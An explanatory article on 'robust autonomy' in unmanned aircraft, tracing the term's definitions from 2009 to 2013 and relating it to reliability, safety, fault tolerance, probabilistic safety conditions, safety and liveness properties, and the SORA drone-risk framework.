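# Robust autonomy: continuing or aborting a mission safely under anomalous conditions

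## Why the term was introduced and the words it needs

Robust autonomy is the ability of an autonomous system, such as an unmanned aircraft, to continue or abort its operation under anomalous conditions without falling below a minimum acceptable level of safety. Tristan Perez of the University of Newcastle in Australia, Brendan Williams of Boeing's Australian research arm and several colleagues developed the idea for such aircraft between 2009 and 2013. They wanted to give aviation regulators a way to judge a machine that takes over the pilot's decisions, including those made when something breaks.

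A 2007 flight test illustrates such a decision. On 18 April, Athena Technologies, which supplied the flight controls, ejected an aileron from an uncrewed, scaled-down F/A-18 fighter with a turbojet engine as it flew over Maryland. (Ailerons are the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll an aircraft to the left or right.) The test was meant to imitate battle damage and was sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Aviation Today's *UAV Adapts to Battle Damage* (2007), the control system detected the damage, adapted to the altered aircraft and recovered its earlier performance, and the aircraft then landed itself. Slides by the avionics company Rockwell Collins (2008) describe the flight as fully autonomous from takeoff to landing.

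The tests grew harsher. DARPA (2008) announced that the aircraft had recovered from losing most of its right wing. FlightGlobal's *Rockwell ready to fly damage tolerant control* lists further trials in which engineers locked the right aileron in neutral to cause an uncontrolled roll, switched off the engine, and finally ejected 80% of the right wing. The aircraft landed every time.

These demonstrations are impressive, but engineers chose each fault and when it occurred. A regulator deciding whether such an aircraft may fly near a town needs to know how often it would cope with faults and weather that nobody chose, and a few successful demonstrations don't establish that.

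### A pilot kept for emergencies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines an unmanned aircraft system (UAS) as an aircraft and its associated elements operated with no pilot on board. *An Overview of UAS Capabilities and Challenges* (Clothier, 2012) quotes this definition and divides the field into remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. *Evaluation of Robust Autonomy and Implications on UAS Certification and Design* (Perez, Williams and de Lamberterie, 2012) explains that ICAO's guidance dealt with the remotely piloted kind because ICAO wanted to stay within its authority and keep the problem manageable. ICAO also treated the remote pilot as a key protection against risk, because it expected the pilot to step in and make decisions in abnormal or emergency situations.

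Industry and researchers saw remote piloting as a stepping stone to aircraft that decide much more for themselves. The trouble is that the remote pilot's job had already shrunk to the hard part. In a remotely operated aircraft the machine needs some autonomy of its own, and the pilot, as Perez, Williams and de Lamberterie, in *Computational Aspects of Probabilistic Assessment of UAS Robust Autonomy*, put it, monitors the flight and makes decisions only in an emergency. Take that person away and the routine flying hardly changes. What disappears is the protection on which the guidance rested. (The protection had a hole in it anyway, since a remote pilot cannot help much when the radio link is the thing that has failed.)

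So regulators needed a way to certify the machine's own decisions. Because designers were proposing neural networks, fuzzy logic, decision trees and many other methods, Perez and colleagues argued for testing the software's behaviour, as an examiner tests a candidate pilot, regardless of how it reaches its decisions. The need remained after 2012. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) found that standards for using formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about software, in aircraft certification still offered relatively little on autonomous operation. It also pointed out that checking software against the rules of the air is necessary but not sufficient, because human pilots also bring airmanship and the experience to cope with the unexpected.

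### The papers, and other uses of the phrase

Perez, Williams and their colleague A. Donaire wrote the first paper for a symposium on intelligent autonomous vehicles in Lecce, Italy, and later cited it as a 2009 paper. Its title refers to "uninhabited vehicles and systems" in general. By March 2011, at an aerospace conference in St Louis, the group had narrowed the subject to unmanned aircraft and linked it to design and certification. Pierre de Lamberterie, then a doctoral student at Newcastle, had joined them. The two 2012 papers followed at an aeronautics congress in Brisbane. One presents the framework and how a regulator might use it, and the other works out the probabilities. Both revise the earlier proposal to use more standard measures of reliability.

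The wording of the definition also changed. In the full papers of 2012, robust autonomy meant continuing in the presence of faults or safely shutting down. The short abstract for the same congress, *Evaluation of Robust Autonomy and Implications on UAS Design* (2012), already used the phrase "faults and anomalous conditions". Then *Risk-management of UAS Robust Autonomy for Integration into Civil Aviation Safety Frameworks* (Perez, Clothier and Williams, 2013) replaced "shut down" with "abort" and added the minimum level of acceptable safety. Reece Clothier, the new co-author, worked on unmanned aircraft at the Queensland University of Technology. The paper combines the group's probabilities with a formal treatment of consequences, so that a regulator could weigh how likely an outcome is against how bad it would be. De Lamberterie's doctoral thesis, *A probabilistic framework for the assessment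 of robust autonomy* (2013), used nearly the same definition and applied the method to a reconnaissance aircraft with faulty actuators (the motors that move its control surfaces).

The definition does not seem to be used much beyond the people who wrote it. The phrase is older and has been used more loosely. The artificial-intelligence association AAAI held a symposium titled *Robust Autonomy* in 2001, where many of the papers dealt with spacecraft and with planning. In an extended abstract from about that time, Kortenkamp, of NASA's Johnson Space Center, wrote that robust autonomous systems should adapt to changes in their surroundings and in their own hardware, such as a robot slowly wearing out on another planet. That is fairly close to the later meaning, though it sets no limit on risk. Campbell (2011), in *Intelligent Autonomy in Robotic Systems*, hoped to make autonomy on aerospace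 missions more robust through smarter robots and better integration of robots with humans, whereas Perez and Williams were asking how to manage when the human is no longer involved.

Research on self-driving cars uses "robust" in another way. *SPACeR* (2025) says that large-scale self-play, in which a driving program learns by interacting with copies of itself, has produced "robust autonomous driving policies", but warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. A driving system with that defect would not be robust in the sense used by Perez and his co-authors. Other writers use different terms for similar ideas. A seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed "resilient" systems, which must remain trustworthy despite unexpected events and leftover design flaws. The review *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*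 (2026) starts from an international standard that lists reliability and safety as separate qualities of software, and argues that autonomous systems need others, including trustworthiness.

### Fault, error and failure in a small aircraft

Robust autonomy takes most of its vocabulary from computer science. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard account, and *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, applies the same family of terms to robots. The terms are easiest to follow on a single machine, such as the 28-kilogram aircraft in the 2012 papers, which is for watching surf conditions a kilometre off the coast. Two ailerons control its roll, and the two halves of a split elevator control its pitch. Each of these four surfaces has its own small motor, called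 a servo.

The surf aircraft qualifies as an autonomous system, but only modestly. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. Lussier and colleagues say more specifically that an autonomous system selects and carries out actions through planning, execution control, situation recognition or diagnosis, and possibly learning. The aircraft meets this definition through diagnosis, because its autopilot can detect a broken servo and rearrange the controls around it. However, Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, separates automated systems, which follow a script however elaborate, from autonomous ones, which make choices, and rearranging four control surfaces could be described as following a script.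 The aircraft is also part of a remotely piloted system. Perez and colleagues allow for this by speaking of varying degrees of autonomy.

Suppose that a gear tooth in the right aileron's servo has cracked. The crack is a *fault*, a defect that can lead to trouble. The fault is dormant while the aircraft flies straight and the gear puts no load on that tooth. Then a gust forces a sharp correction and the tooth breaks, which makes the fault active. The servo's shaft is now at the wrong angle. That is an *error*, a part of the system's state that can cause a failure. When the servo does not deliver the angle that the autopilot commanded, it has suffered a *failure*, a departure from correct service.

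The dead servo is a new fault for the autopilot, but the aircraft has not failed yet. The error is that the software keeps calculating with an angle the aileron no longer has. This error is latent until something detects it. If nothing corrects it, the aircraft drifts off its path, which is a failure of the aircraft. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, names the steps in this chain: activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns an error into a failure, and causation makes the failure of one part a fault in whatever depends on it. "Surviving a failure" usually means that a part failed without the whole system failing.

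*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. For a servo, Perez and colleagues start from the probability that the fault arrives during the mission, given that it had not arrived when the mission began:

P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t)

Here T is the servo's time to failure, t is the start of the mission and Δt is its length. The authors call this figure the component's reliability, but strictly it is the probability that the component fails during the mission, and the reliability is one minus that. Their example gives each aileron servo a probability of 0.0794 and each elevator servo 0.0397, which leaves a probability of 0.7619 that a mission has no fault. Nearly one flight in four would have a servo fault, so they presumably chose the numbers to demonstrate the method. The example is still useful because it shows that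 if every servo fault caused the aircraft to fail, its reliability could not exceed 0.76, so any higher reliability has to come from how the aircraft handles its faults.

*Safety* is a different property, which Lussier and colleagues define as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Regulators work with degrees of risk, so for their purposes a better definition is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. The surf aircraft is very safe when it is locked in a shed, although it delivers no service there. It is unsafe if it keeps filming on schedule above a crowded beach while a second servo is failing, even though it is still delivering its service.

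### Tolerating the fault, or stopping

*Fault tolerance* is the delivery of correct service despite active faults. The system first detects the error, commonly by comparing sensor readings with the predictions of a mathematical model of the aircraft, and then recovers from it. A computer can often roll back to a saved earlier state, but an aircraft cannot return to where it was five seconds ago, and Lussier and colleagues note that rollback is also poorly suited to hard real-time deadlines. The system can instead roll forward to a new acceptable state, perhaps with reduced performance, or compensate if it has enough redundancy to cancel the error.

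The surf aircraft's software compensates by identifying the bad servo and redistributing the required roll and pitch among the surfaces that still work. In simulations by Perez and colleagues, detection and reconfiguration took about 12 seconds on average. At 30 metres a second, the upper limit they set on airspeed, the aircraft covers about 360 metres before the correction takes effect.

Spare parts help only when one cause does not disable them all. A cracked gear is a physical fault and affects only one servo. A wrong sign in the control software is a design fault and is in every copy, so redundancy against design faults requires components designed differently by separate teams. An alternative is a safety bag, a component that intercepts commands and rejects any that break a fixed set of safety rules. An operator who enters the wrong waypoint introduces an interaction fault, and the remedy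 may be to check the instruction before the aircraft acts on it.

*Robustness* is the hardest of these words to define. Lussier and colleagues mention that the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had recorded seventeen definitions. In the broad sense, robustness covers every adverse situation and includes fault tolerance. Lussier and colleagues prefer to separate the two, so that robustness deals with an uncertain environment and fault tolerance with faults in the system's own resources. By that division, a 20-knot wind tests the surf aircraft's robustness, and the cracked gear tests its fault tolerance. Salt spray that clogs an airspeed sensor is harder to classify because the cause is outside the aircraft and the damage is inside, and they concede that sensors and other input devices blur the line. Perez and colleagues use the broad sense, in which a thing keeps some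 attribute under uncertain conditions, so "robust" in robust autonomy covers the wind, the gear and the spray.

Even the broad sense excludes a justified abort if the attribute that persists has to be correct service. An aircraft that breaks off its survey and lands has stopped delivering the service, though landing may have been the right decision. Safety engineers call a system *fail-operational* if it keeps working after one of its parts fails, and *fail-safe* if it stops in a safe state, one in which it can remain at acceptable risk. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that writers on automated driving often use both terms without defining them, and that the published meanings are partly ambiguous. It proposes a scheme that also includes *fail-degraded* systems, which carry on with reduced performance, and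 *fail-unsafe* ones.

The surf aircraft is fail-operational if it loses a servo and still completes its survey within the usual tolerances, and fail-safe if it gives up the survey and lands. Because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and the nearest safe state may be several minutes of controlled flight away, even a fail-safe aircraft needs flight controls that keep working after the fault. The clearest example is the trial of the damaged F/A-18 without an engine. The aircraft could not have continued any mission, but its controls still held it to a fixed trajectory until it landed safely.

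## What robust autonomy means and how it combines reliability and safety

In 2012, Perez and colleagues defined robust autonomy as the ability of an autonomous system to "either continue its operation in the presence of faults or safely shut down". A year later, Perez and colleagues defined it as the ability to "continue or abort its operation whilst not breaching a minimum level of acceptable safety" under anomalous conditions. The same aircraft can meet one definition and fail the other.

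In the 2012 version, "safely" qualifies only the shutting down. Read literally, that definition covers the surf aircraft that keeps filming above a crowded beach while a second servo is failing, because the aircraft has continued its operation in the presence of a fault. Perez and colleagues surely didn't intend this, since elsewhere in the same paper they write about ensuring an acceptable level of safety. The most important change in the 2013 version is that the safety limit covers continuing as well as aborting, so the aircraft no longer meets the definition. De Lamberterie's thesis uses a wording between the two, which keeps "shut down safely" and adds the minimum level of safety after it.

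The change from "shut down" to "abort" matters because an aircraft that shuts down in the air falls. Aborting means giving up only the mission's goal, so the aircraft can still fly on to a safe state, as it usually must. Bringing it down is occasionally acceptable. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011) describes an automated flight manager that first steers away from populated areas, then chooses between a degraded flight plan, a controlled landing somewhere empty, and "intentional flight termination", which means bringing the aircraft down on purpose.

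Replacing "faults" with "anomalous conditions" made less difference in practice, because the 2013 list is almost the same as the 2012 one. The new term fits the list better, since even the 2012 version included the presence of other aircraft, which is not a defect.

Finally, a "minimum level of acceptable safety" is a threshold, whereas "safely" leaves each reader to decide what is safe enough. Somebody has to set that threshold, and setting it means accepting that some risk will remain. Perez and colleagues had already argued for accepting this in 2012, using a comparison with pilots' tests. Examiners expect a candidate to follow accepted practice and give the aircraft the best chance of a good outcome, but not to achieve one in every simulated emergency.

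### The definition as a condition

With safety as a limit on risk, the 2013 definition translates into a condition on probabilities. Let A be the list of anomalies for which a regulator judges the system, H the event that unacceptable harm occurs, r the system's way of responding, and p* the highest acceptable probability of harm. The system is robustly autonomous if, for every anomaly a in A,

P(H | a, r) ≤ p*

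In words, whichever anomaly occurs, the chance that harm follows is no higher than the limit, given how the system responds. Continuing and aborting don't appear separately because both are possible parts of the response. Harm has to be counted until the system either completes its mission normally or reaches a safe state. If counting stopped when the mission ended, a crash one second after an abort would not count.

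A looser condition takes an average over the anomalies:

Σ P(a) · P(H | a, r) ≤ p*

Here P(a) is the share of all anomalies that are of kind a. For example, a hypothetical drone might have p* set at one in a thousand. Of every hundred anomalies, 99 are lost radio links, each with a one in 10,000 chance of harm, and one is a jammed elevator, with a one in 20 chance. The average chance of harm is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006, which is below p*, so the drone passes. It fails the strict condition because a jammed elevator carries fifty times the permitted risk.

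The measure in the 2012 papers is an average of this sort, and it also includes flights with no fault. Such an average can hide very poor performance in particular conditions. Perez and colleagues simulated the surf aircraft's approach to the landing area and calculated an overall probability of 0.76 that it would stay within the required five metres horizontally of its planned path. From their figures, the probability is 0.59 for flights with a servo fault alone. For a servo fault in a 20-knot wind it is 0.018, whichever servo fails, and in their example that combination would arise on about one flight in fifteen. Straying from a path is not in itself harm, so these numbers don't show that the aircraft was dangerous, but averaging would hide a probability of harm in the same way.

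There are good reasons to prefer the strict condition to an average. An average would let a manufacturer offset a neglected, deadly fault by improving the response to a common and nearly harmless one, even though the deadly fault would still endanger the people below. The strict condition also doesn't require knowing how common each anomaly is, which for rare anomalies is often a guess.

The strict condition also has a problem, because no system could meet it without some restriction on the list A. If every control surface fails at once above a full stadium, for example, no response will bring the risk down to one in a thousand. A regulator using the strict condition would therefore have to leave some anomalies off the list or allow a higher p* for the rarest ones.

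The strict condition also becomes harder to meet as the descriptions get finer. In the surf example, "a servo fault" is a single anomaly with a score of 0.59. If it is split by wind speed, one of the resulting anomalies scores 0.018, although the aircraft is the same. So the person who writes the list of anomalies has about as much influence on the verdict as the person who sets p*. The average stays the same however finely the cases are divided.

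A long list also creates a statistical problem, because the worst entry may be partly due to chance. For bank angle, the lowest of the fifteen estimates is 0.892, for a faulty left aileron in still air. The same fault scored 0.931 and 0.941 in wind. Still air should be easier, and each estimate came from a hundred simulated flights, so the low figure may well be due to chance.

The 2013 wording fits the strict condition better because it describes a level that the system must not breach and does not mention typical or average cases. However, the same paper uses a loss function, which scores how undesirable each outcome is. Decision theory normally multiplies such losses by their probabilities and adds them up, which produces another average. The definition therefore seems stricter than the methods proposed for applying it. A regulator could reduce the mismatch by looking at the figures for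 each fault and wind speed, which the 2012 papers provide, as well as the totals.

### Where reliability comes in

Perez and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the term "robust autonomy" "combines reliability, safety, and robustness". A robust system maintains some attribute under anomalous conditions. For safety, that attribute is acceptable risk, so an aircraft can abandon its survey and still count as robust if the risk stays acceptable.

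Reliability is less obvious in the definition. The strict condition assumes an anomaly has already happened, so it does not depend on how often servos fail. An aircraft that loses a servo on every fourth flight meets the condition if its response keeps the risk low enough each time.

The 2012 measure includes reliability because it weights each result by the probability of the fault, so better servos improve the score even if the software stays the same. Lussier and colleagues observe that a system can use fault tolerance to improve its reliability, by switching to an alternative procedure, or its safety, by moving to a safe state. Robust autonomy allows both, and the option to continue the mission draws on the first. But no amount of reliability makes up for a breach of the safety limit.

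The two qualities can vary separately, as four versions of the surf aircraft show:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | It completes 99 surveys in 100. On the other flight it comes down in empty water. | It loses a servo on one flight in four, gives up the survey and returns over the sea. |
| **Unsafe** | It completes 99 surveys in 100. On the other flight it comes down among bathers. | It loses a servo on one flight in four and sometimes comes down among bathers. |

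The two reliable aircraft could be identical machines on different routes. Safety depends on where the machine operates as well as on how it works. For this reason, Perez and colleagues suggest that a search-and-rescue aircraft at sea might need a lower probability of good performance than one monitoring bushfires. The aircraft that loses a servo on every fourth flight and returns over the sea could satisfy the definition of robust autonomy, even though it fails so often that its owner would probably want to replace it.

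### Whether the mission has to succeed

That unreliable but safe aircraft raises the question of how useless a system can be and still count as robustly autonomous. Examples of three delivery drones help answer it.

The first drone always delivers. When one of its motors weakens, it keeps to the shortest route, over a school playground, despite a high risk of falling on someone. It therefore fails the condition, regardless of its delivery record.

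The second lands at every alarm. It passes if its unplanned landings are safe enough, even if few parcels arrive. If a sensor wrongly reports a failing battery, the only anomaly is the false alarm, so the risk of the needless landing counts only if the list A includes false alarms. It should include them, because needless landings can make a very cautious drone more dangerous than a less cautious one. Suppose each unplanned landing has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. A drone with an alarm every ten flights then adds a risk of one in 100,000 to each flight, while a drone with an alarm every thousand flights adds one in 10 million.

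The third drone never takes off. Like the surf aircraft locked in its shed, it hurts nobody, so it meets any numerical limit. One could argue that the definition doesn't apply to it, because it has no operation to continue or abort. But a drone that rises a metre above its pad, hovers for a second and aborts does have an operation, and its risk is still tiny.

The best argument that robust autonomy requires some mission success rests on the word "ability" in its definition. A pianist who can play loudly or softly must be able to do both, and by analogy a drone that can only abort lacks half of the ability. The surrounding work supports this reading. Perez and colleagues wanted to evaluate performance against mission requirements as well as safety, and their examples of performance indices include reaching a required location. Saying that the term includes reliability would also mean little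 if a drone that delivers nothing could qualify. Failing some missions is also dangerous, since a person with a snakebite may die if the drone carrying antivenom turns back.

The best counterargument is that the definition lets a system "either continue or abort" and sets a limit only on safety, so a system that always aborts within that limit meets the definition. This reading also suits the regulators for whom Perez and colleagues were writing. An aviation authority protects people in the air and on the ground, and leaves late parcels to the operator and its customers. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), writing on unmanned aircraft, likewise distinguish mission management, which pursues the operator's goals, from contingency management, which handles the failure of a plan. The National Academies volume ties certification of an aircraft's decisions to keeping risk acceptable, and its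 flight manager gives priority to maximising safety margins over efficiency.

The second argument is stronger. If a system had to be able both to continue and to abort after each anomaly, no single-engined aircraft could qualify, since none can complete a long mission after its engine stops. If the system had to be able to continue after only some anomalies, a single trivial one would be enough, because the definition doesn't say how many. The antivenom case doesn't change this, because it makes delivery matter only if the regulator counts the patient's death as harm, and then the safety limit already covers it.

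A useful drone therefore needs a separate requirement, for example that it complete the mission with probability at least q. The 2012 measures include both kinds of requirement without labelling them. Bank angle mainly concerns keeping the aircraft flying, while position error may affect safety or only the quality of the survey, depending on what lies beside the path.

### Safety properties in computer science

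In computer science, Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) made a similar distinction decades earlier, though it used the word "safety" in a different sense. When several processes run at once, their steps can interleave in too many ways to test, so Lamport wanted proofs. He found that he needed two essentially different kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen.

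In Lamport's example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer never drops below zero or exceeds the buffer's capacity. A producer that never sends a message satisfies this property, just as a drone that never takes off never enters a no-fly zone. Lamport later summed up safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

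Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. (A program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever.) A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is some point i such that

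σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. In other words, a violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing that comes later can undo it, so a finite run is enough to prove it. A flight log that shows the drone inside a no-fly zone proves that it has broken the rule against entering.

The requirement that a drone eventually lands is a liveness property, because a drone still in the air when the log ends might land later. Alpern and Schneider illustrate this kind of property with Cicero's remark that while there's life there's hope. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. If the drone must land within ten minutes of an alarm, a log that shows it still flying after eleven minutes proves a violation. Engineers who want to check from flight logs that a drone aborts when it should would do well to set a time limit for the abort.

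Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a drone may be instructed to deliver a parcel and to stay out of a no-fly zone until it has done so. The safety property forbids entering the zone before delivery, and the liveness property requires eventual delivery. A drone that never takes off satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

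In this formal sense, a safety property can forbid any event that happens at a definite point, whether or not the event causes harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is a queue in which the "bad thing" is serving a request before an earlier one. Conversely, the requirement that an aircraft eventually lands matters a great deal to safety engineers, but without a deadline it is a liveness property.

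### Why a limit on probability is not about single runs

The condition for robust autonomy doesn't meet Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, although it resembles one in that it rules something out and a machine that does nothing can satisfy it. If p* is one in a thousand and a drone crashes after its elevator jams, the crash doesn't prove that the drone exceeds the limit, because a drone within the limit will occasionally crash too. A good landing doesn't prove that the drone is within the limit either.

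The problem is more than a shortage of evidence, because being within the limit on crash probability is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Whether a program has such a property depends only on which executions are possible. Two drones could have exactly the same possible flights after a jammed elevator, some ending in a crash and others in a safe landing, even if the first crashes with probability 0.0005 and the second with probability 0.01. Any such property must hold for both drones or for neither, but only the first is within the limit.

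Averages cause the same difficulty. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* gives the example of a server. One slow reply refutes the claim that the maximum response time is under ten milliseconds, but not the claim that the average is. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) handles such requirements by defining properties of whole sets of executions. Its examples include service level agreements, in which a supplier promises an overall standard of service. The two drones have the same set of executions, however, so the description of each must also include the probabilities.

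*Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) includes probabilities by representing a system's behaviour as a tree. Each branch leads from one state to a possible next state and carries a probability. For the drone, the tree could begin when the elevator jams. "The probability of a crash is at most p*" is then a safety property of the whole tree. If the claim is false, some finite set of finite paths ends in crashes and has a total probability of more than p*. Those paths together prove the violation, though no single path does.

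The words "at most" matter because, as Katoen and colleagues show, a strict bound on the probability of a crash is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Suppose an aircraft with a jammed elevator keeps trying to land. On each attempt it crashes with probability 0.4, lands safely with probability 0.4, and otherwise goes round to try again. The probability that it has crashed is 0.4 after one attempt, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three, and it approaches 0.5 without reaching it in any finite number of attempts. Over unlimited attempts it is exactly 0.5, so the aircraft breaks a rule that the probability of a crash must be *less than* 0.5, but no finite part of the tree proves this. No regulator could measure risk finely enough for the distinction to matter in practice, but it is a reason to write the condition with ≤.

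In this scheme, the requirement that a drone eventually delivers with probability at least q is a liveness property. Lamport's distinction between safety and liveness therefore still applies when requirements are probabilistic, and it matches the choice between limiting harm and requiring mission success.

A proof of this kind needs the probability of each branch, which comes from a model, whereas real flights provide only samples. A drone with a 0.002 chance of causing harm after a jammed elevator, twice the limit, has about a one in seven chance of getting through a thousand jammed elevators without harming anyone. A clean record of that length would be good evidence that a drone is safe enough, but a drone that exceeds the limit could still achieve it.

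### Resilience and graceful degradation

Engineers have two other terms for systems that cope well with trouble, and people can easily mistake either of them for robust autonomy.

*Resilience* is how well a system keeps or regains its ability to function. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) applies the idea to autonomous ships, which may spend long periods at sea with nobody aboard to notice or fix a problem. It distinguishes a disturbance, such as a fouled propeller, from a disruption, which is the loss of capability that may follow. A resilient ship prevents some disturbances from becoming disruptions. When a disruption does occur, the ship's response limits the loss, and its recovery restores as much capability as possible as quickly as possible.

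A system can be robustly autonomous without recovering from a failure. If a cargo ship's engine fails and the ship anchors clear of other traffic to wait for a tug, it has aborted safely. Another ship might drift across a busy shipping lane for an hour, restart its engine and arrive on time. It has recovered, but it has breached the safety limit if the risk of a collision during that hour was too high. Gorman and Payne write about keeping the risk to the system's own future performance acceptable, whereas a regulator is also concerned with harm to other people.

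Gorman and Payne's criticism of conventional reliability analysis does apply to robust autonomy. Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of individual parts to give the probability that the whole system fails. The criticism is that this treats the probability of a failure and its severity as separate. In an autonomous system the two are usually linked, because the system senses the trouble and reacts, and the reaction affects how far the damage spreads. The condition P(H | a, r) ≤ p* accounts for this by including the response r, so failure rates for the ship's pumps and engines would not be enough to check it.

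*Graceful degradation* means that performance declines in stages when something goes wrong, instead of collapsing at once. It often helps achieve robust autonomy, since an aircraft that can still turn slowly has more places to land than one that cannot turn at all. But a system that degrades gracefully can still be too dangerous. For example, a delivery drone with a failing motor might slow down and then drop its less urgent stops, but stay above a crowd the whole time.

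The surf aircraft shows why reliability and safety need separate tests. Perez and colleagues rank its requirements by the pilots' adage "aviate, navigate, communicate", and they expect a system in difficulty to give up the lower priorities first. The simulated aircraft roughly followed this order. With a servo fault in a 20-knot wind, it kept its bank angle within limits with an estimated probability of at least 0.94, but had almost no chance of staying within five metres of its path. Over open water that deviation might be harmless, but beside a crowded pier it could breach the safety limit.

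## What counts as an anomalous condition

An anomalous condition is a fault, or a situation in the surroundings, that lies outside what the system meets in normal operation. A regulator who assesses an aircraft one anomaly at a time has to decide which situations fit this definition, which is hard because what is normal depends on how the aircraft is used. A 20-knot wind is abnormal for a photography drone but normal for an aircraft that monitors bushfires.

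### Named and unnamed trouble

Lussier and colleagues begin with what the designers wrote down. Nominal situations are those of ordinary operation, and all others are adverse. The specification names some adverse situations, and nobody expected the rest. They use the term "extra-tolerance" for correct service in the unexpected ones, because the system then copes with more than its specification requires. Their distinction between faults in the system and uncertainty in its surroundings cuts across this, so the surf aircraft can meet four sorts of adverse situation:

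| | The specification names it | The specification doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault in the aircraft** | One servo jams. | Two servos from the same bad batch jam within a minute. |
| **Situation in the surroundings** | The wind reaches 20 knots. | A kite line hangs across the approach path. |

The specification determines which column a situation belongs in. If an engineer adds kite lines to the specification, they move to the left column, even though the aircraft and the kites haven't changed. Adding them is still useful, because once a situation is named, engineers can simulate it, write a response and estimate how often the response works.

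The remedy depends partly on which row a condition belongs in. For a broken part, the usual remedy is to diagnose it and shift its work to other parts. For uncertain surroundings, Lussier and colleagues suggest doing one job by several different methods, such as detecting obstacles with a camera, a laser and a bumper, so that the bumper still works when fog blocks the camera's view.

### The operational design domain

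Engineers of self-driving cars draw the boundary with an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. A car's domain might be motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 km/h. Official definitions typically mention weather, geography, time of day, traffic and the type of road. Some systems also adjust within their domain, for instance by switching off automatic lane changes in heavy traffic.

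Leaving the domain isn't always an anomaly. The hypothetical car leaves its domain at every motorway exit, and its designers planned for that. An anomaly can also occur without the car leaving its domain. If the front camera fails on a sunny, empty motorway, the car is still in its domain, because the domain describes the car's surroundings and not whether its parts are working.

A definition of "anomalous" for cars therefore needs at least two clauses, one for faults and one for unplanned departures from the domain. The definition still depends heavily on how finely the makers describe the domain. "Without snow" is easy to check from a weather report, but it doesn't specify what the car should do in fine weather about a heap of snow that a plough left on the hard shoulder.

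### Normal, abnormal and emergency states

Drone regulators draw the boundary differently. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities, wrote the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for deciding what evidence an operator must supply before a drone operation can go ahead. The current version is *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it with some changes in September 2025, in its *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The June 2026 revision of EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* still treats 2.5 as the latest version.

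SORA classifies the state of an operation by the kind of procedure that can deal with it:

| State | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Standard procedures are enough. | Carry on. |
| **Abnormal** | Standard procedures are no longer enough, but nobody is in immediate danger. | Contingency procedures, such as returning home |
| **Emergency** (loss of control) | No contingency procedure can handle the situation, or its outcome "highly relies on providence". | Emergency procedures, such as landing at once or deliberately ending the flight |

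EASA's examples of an abnormal situation include reduced engine performance and a failure that a backup can cover. In slides on the new version, EASA (2023) labelled the abnormal state "undesired" and the emergency state "unrecovered".

Contingency procedures should either return the flight to normal or allow it to stop safely, which is very close to the choice in robust autonomy between continuing and aborting. In one respect, though, the definitions don't suit an autonomous aircraft. JARUS intends SORA to apply at every level of automation, yet an operation counts as "in control" only if the remote crew can manage the situation. Without a crew, the regulator would have to ask whether the software can manage it. (SORA also uses "robustness" in a sense of its own, for how much a safety measure reduces risk combined with how certain that reduction is.)

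SORA also attaches the states to regions of space. The drone normally stays inside the *flight geography*. Around this lies the *contingency volume*, and entering it always counts as abnormal. If the drone reaches the outer edge of the contingency volume, emergency procedures should begin, and the drone should come down within the *ground risk buffer*, a strip of ground around the outside. These regions make it possible to classify a drone's state without knowing why it has strayed. But a drone can also be in an abnormal state inside its flight geography, and if it loses propulsion there, the crew may start emergency procedures immediately.

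The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to stop or turn round. EASA works through the case of a multirotor flying at 10 metres a second. It allows 3 metres for satellite navigation error, 3 for imperfect position holding, 1 for map error, 10 for a one-second reaction and 5.1 for stopping, which makes 22.1 metres. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so the last term becomes the radius of a turn,

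V² / (g tan Φ)

where V is its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and Φ its bank angle, which EASA assumes is at most 30 degrees.

An operator needs more empty land or sea if the monitor is slow. At 30 metres a second, the surf aircraft would have a turning radius of 159 metres and, if it reacted within one second, would need a contingency volume 196 metres wide. In the simulations by Perez and colleagues, it needed 12 seconds on average to deal with a servo fault. If it flew straight outwards for that long, the volume would have to be 526 metres wide, and some faults would take longer.

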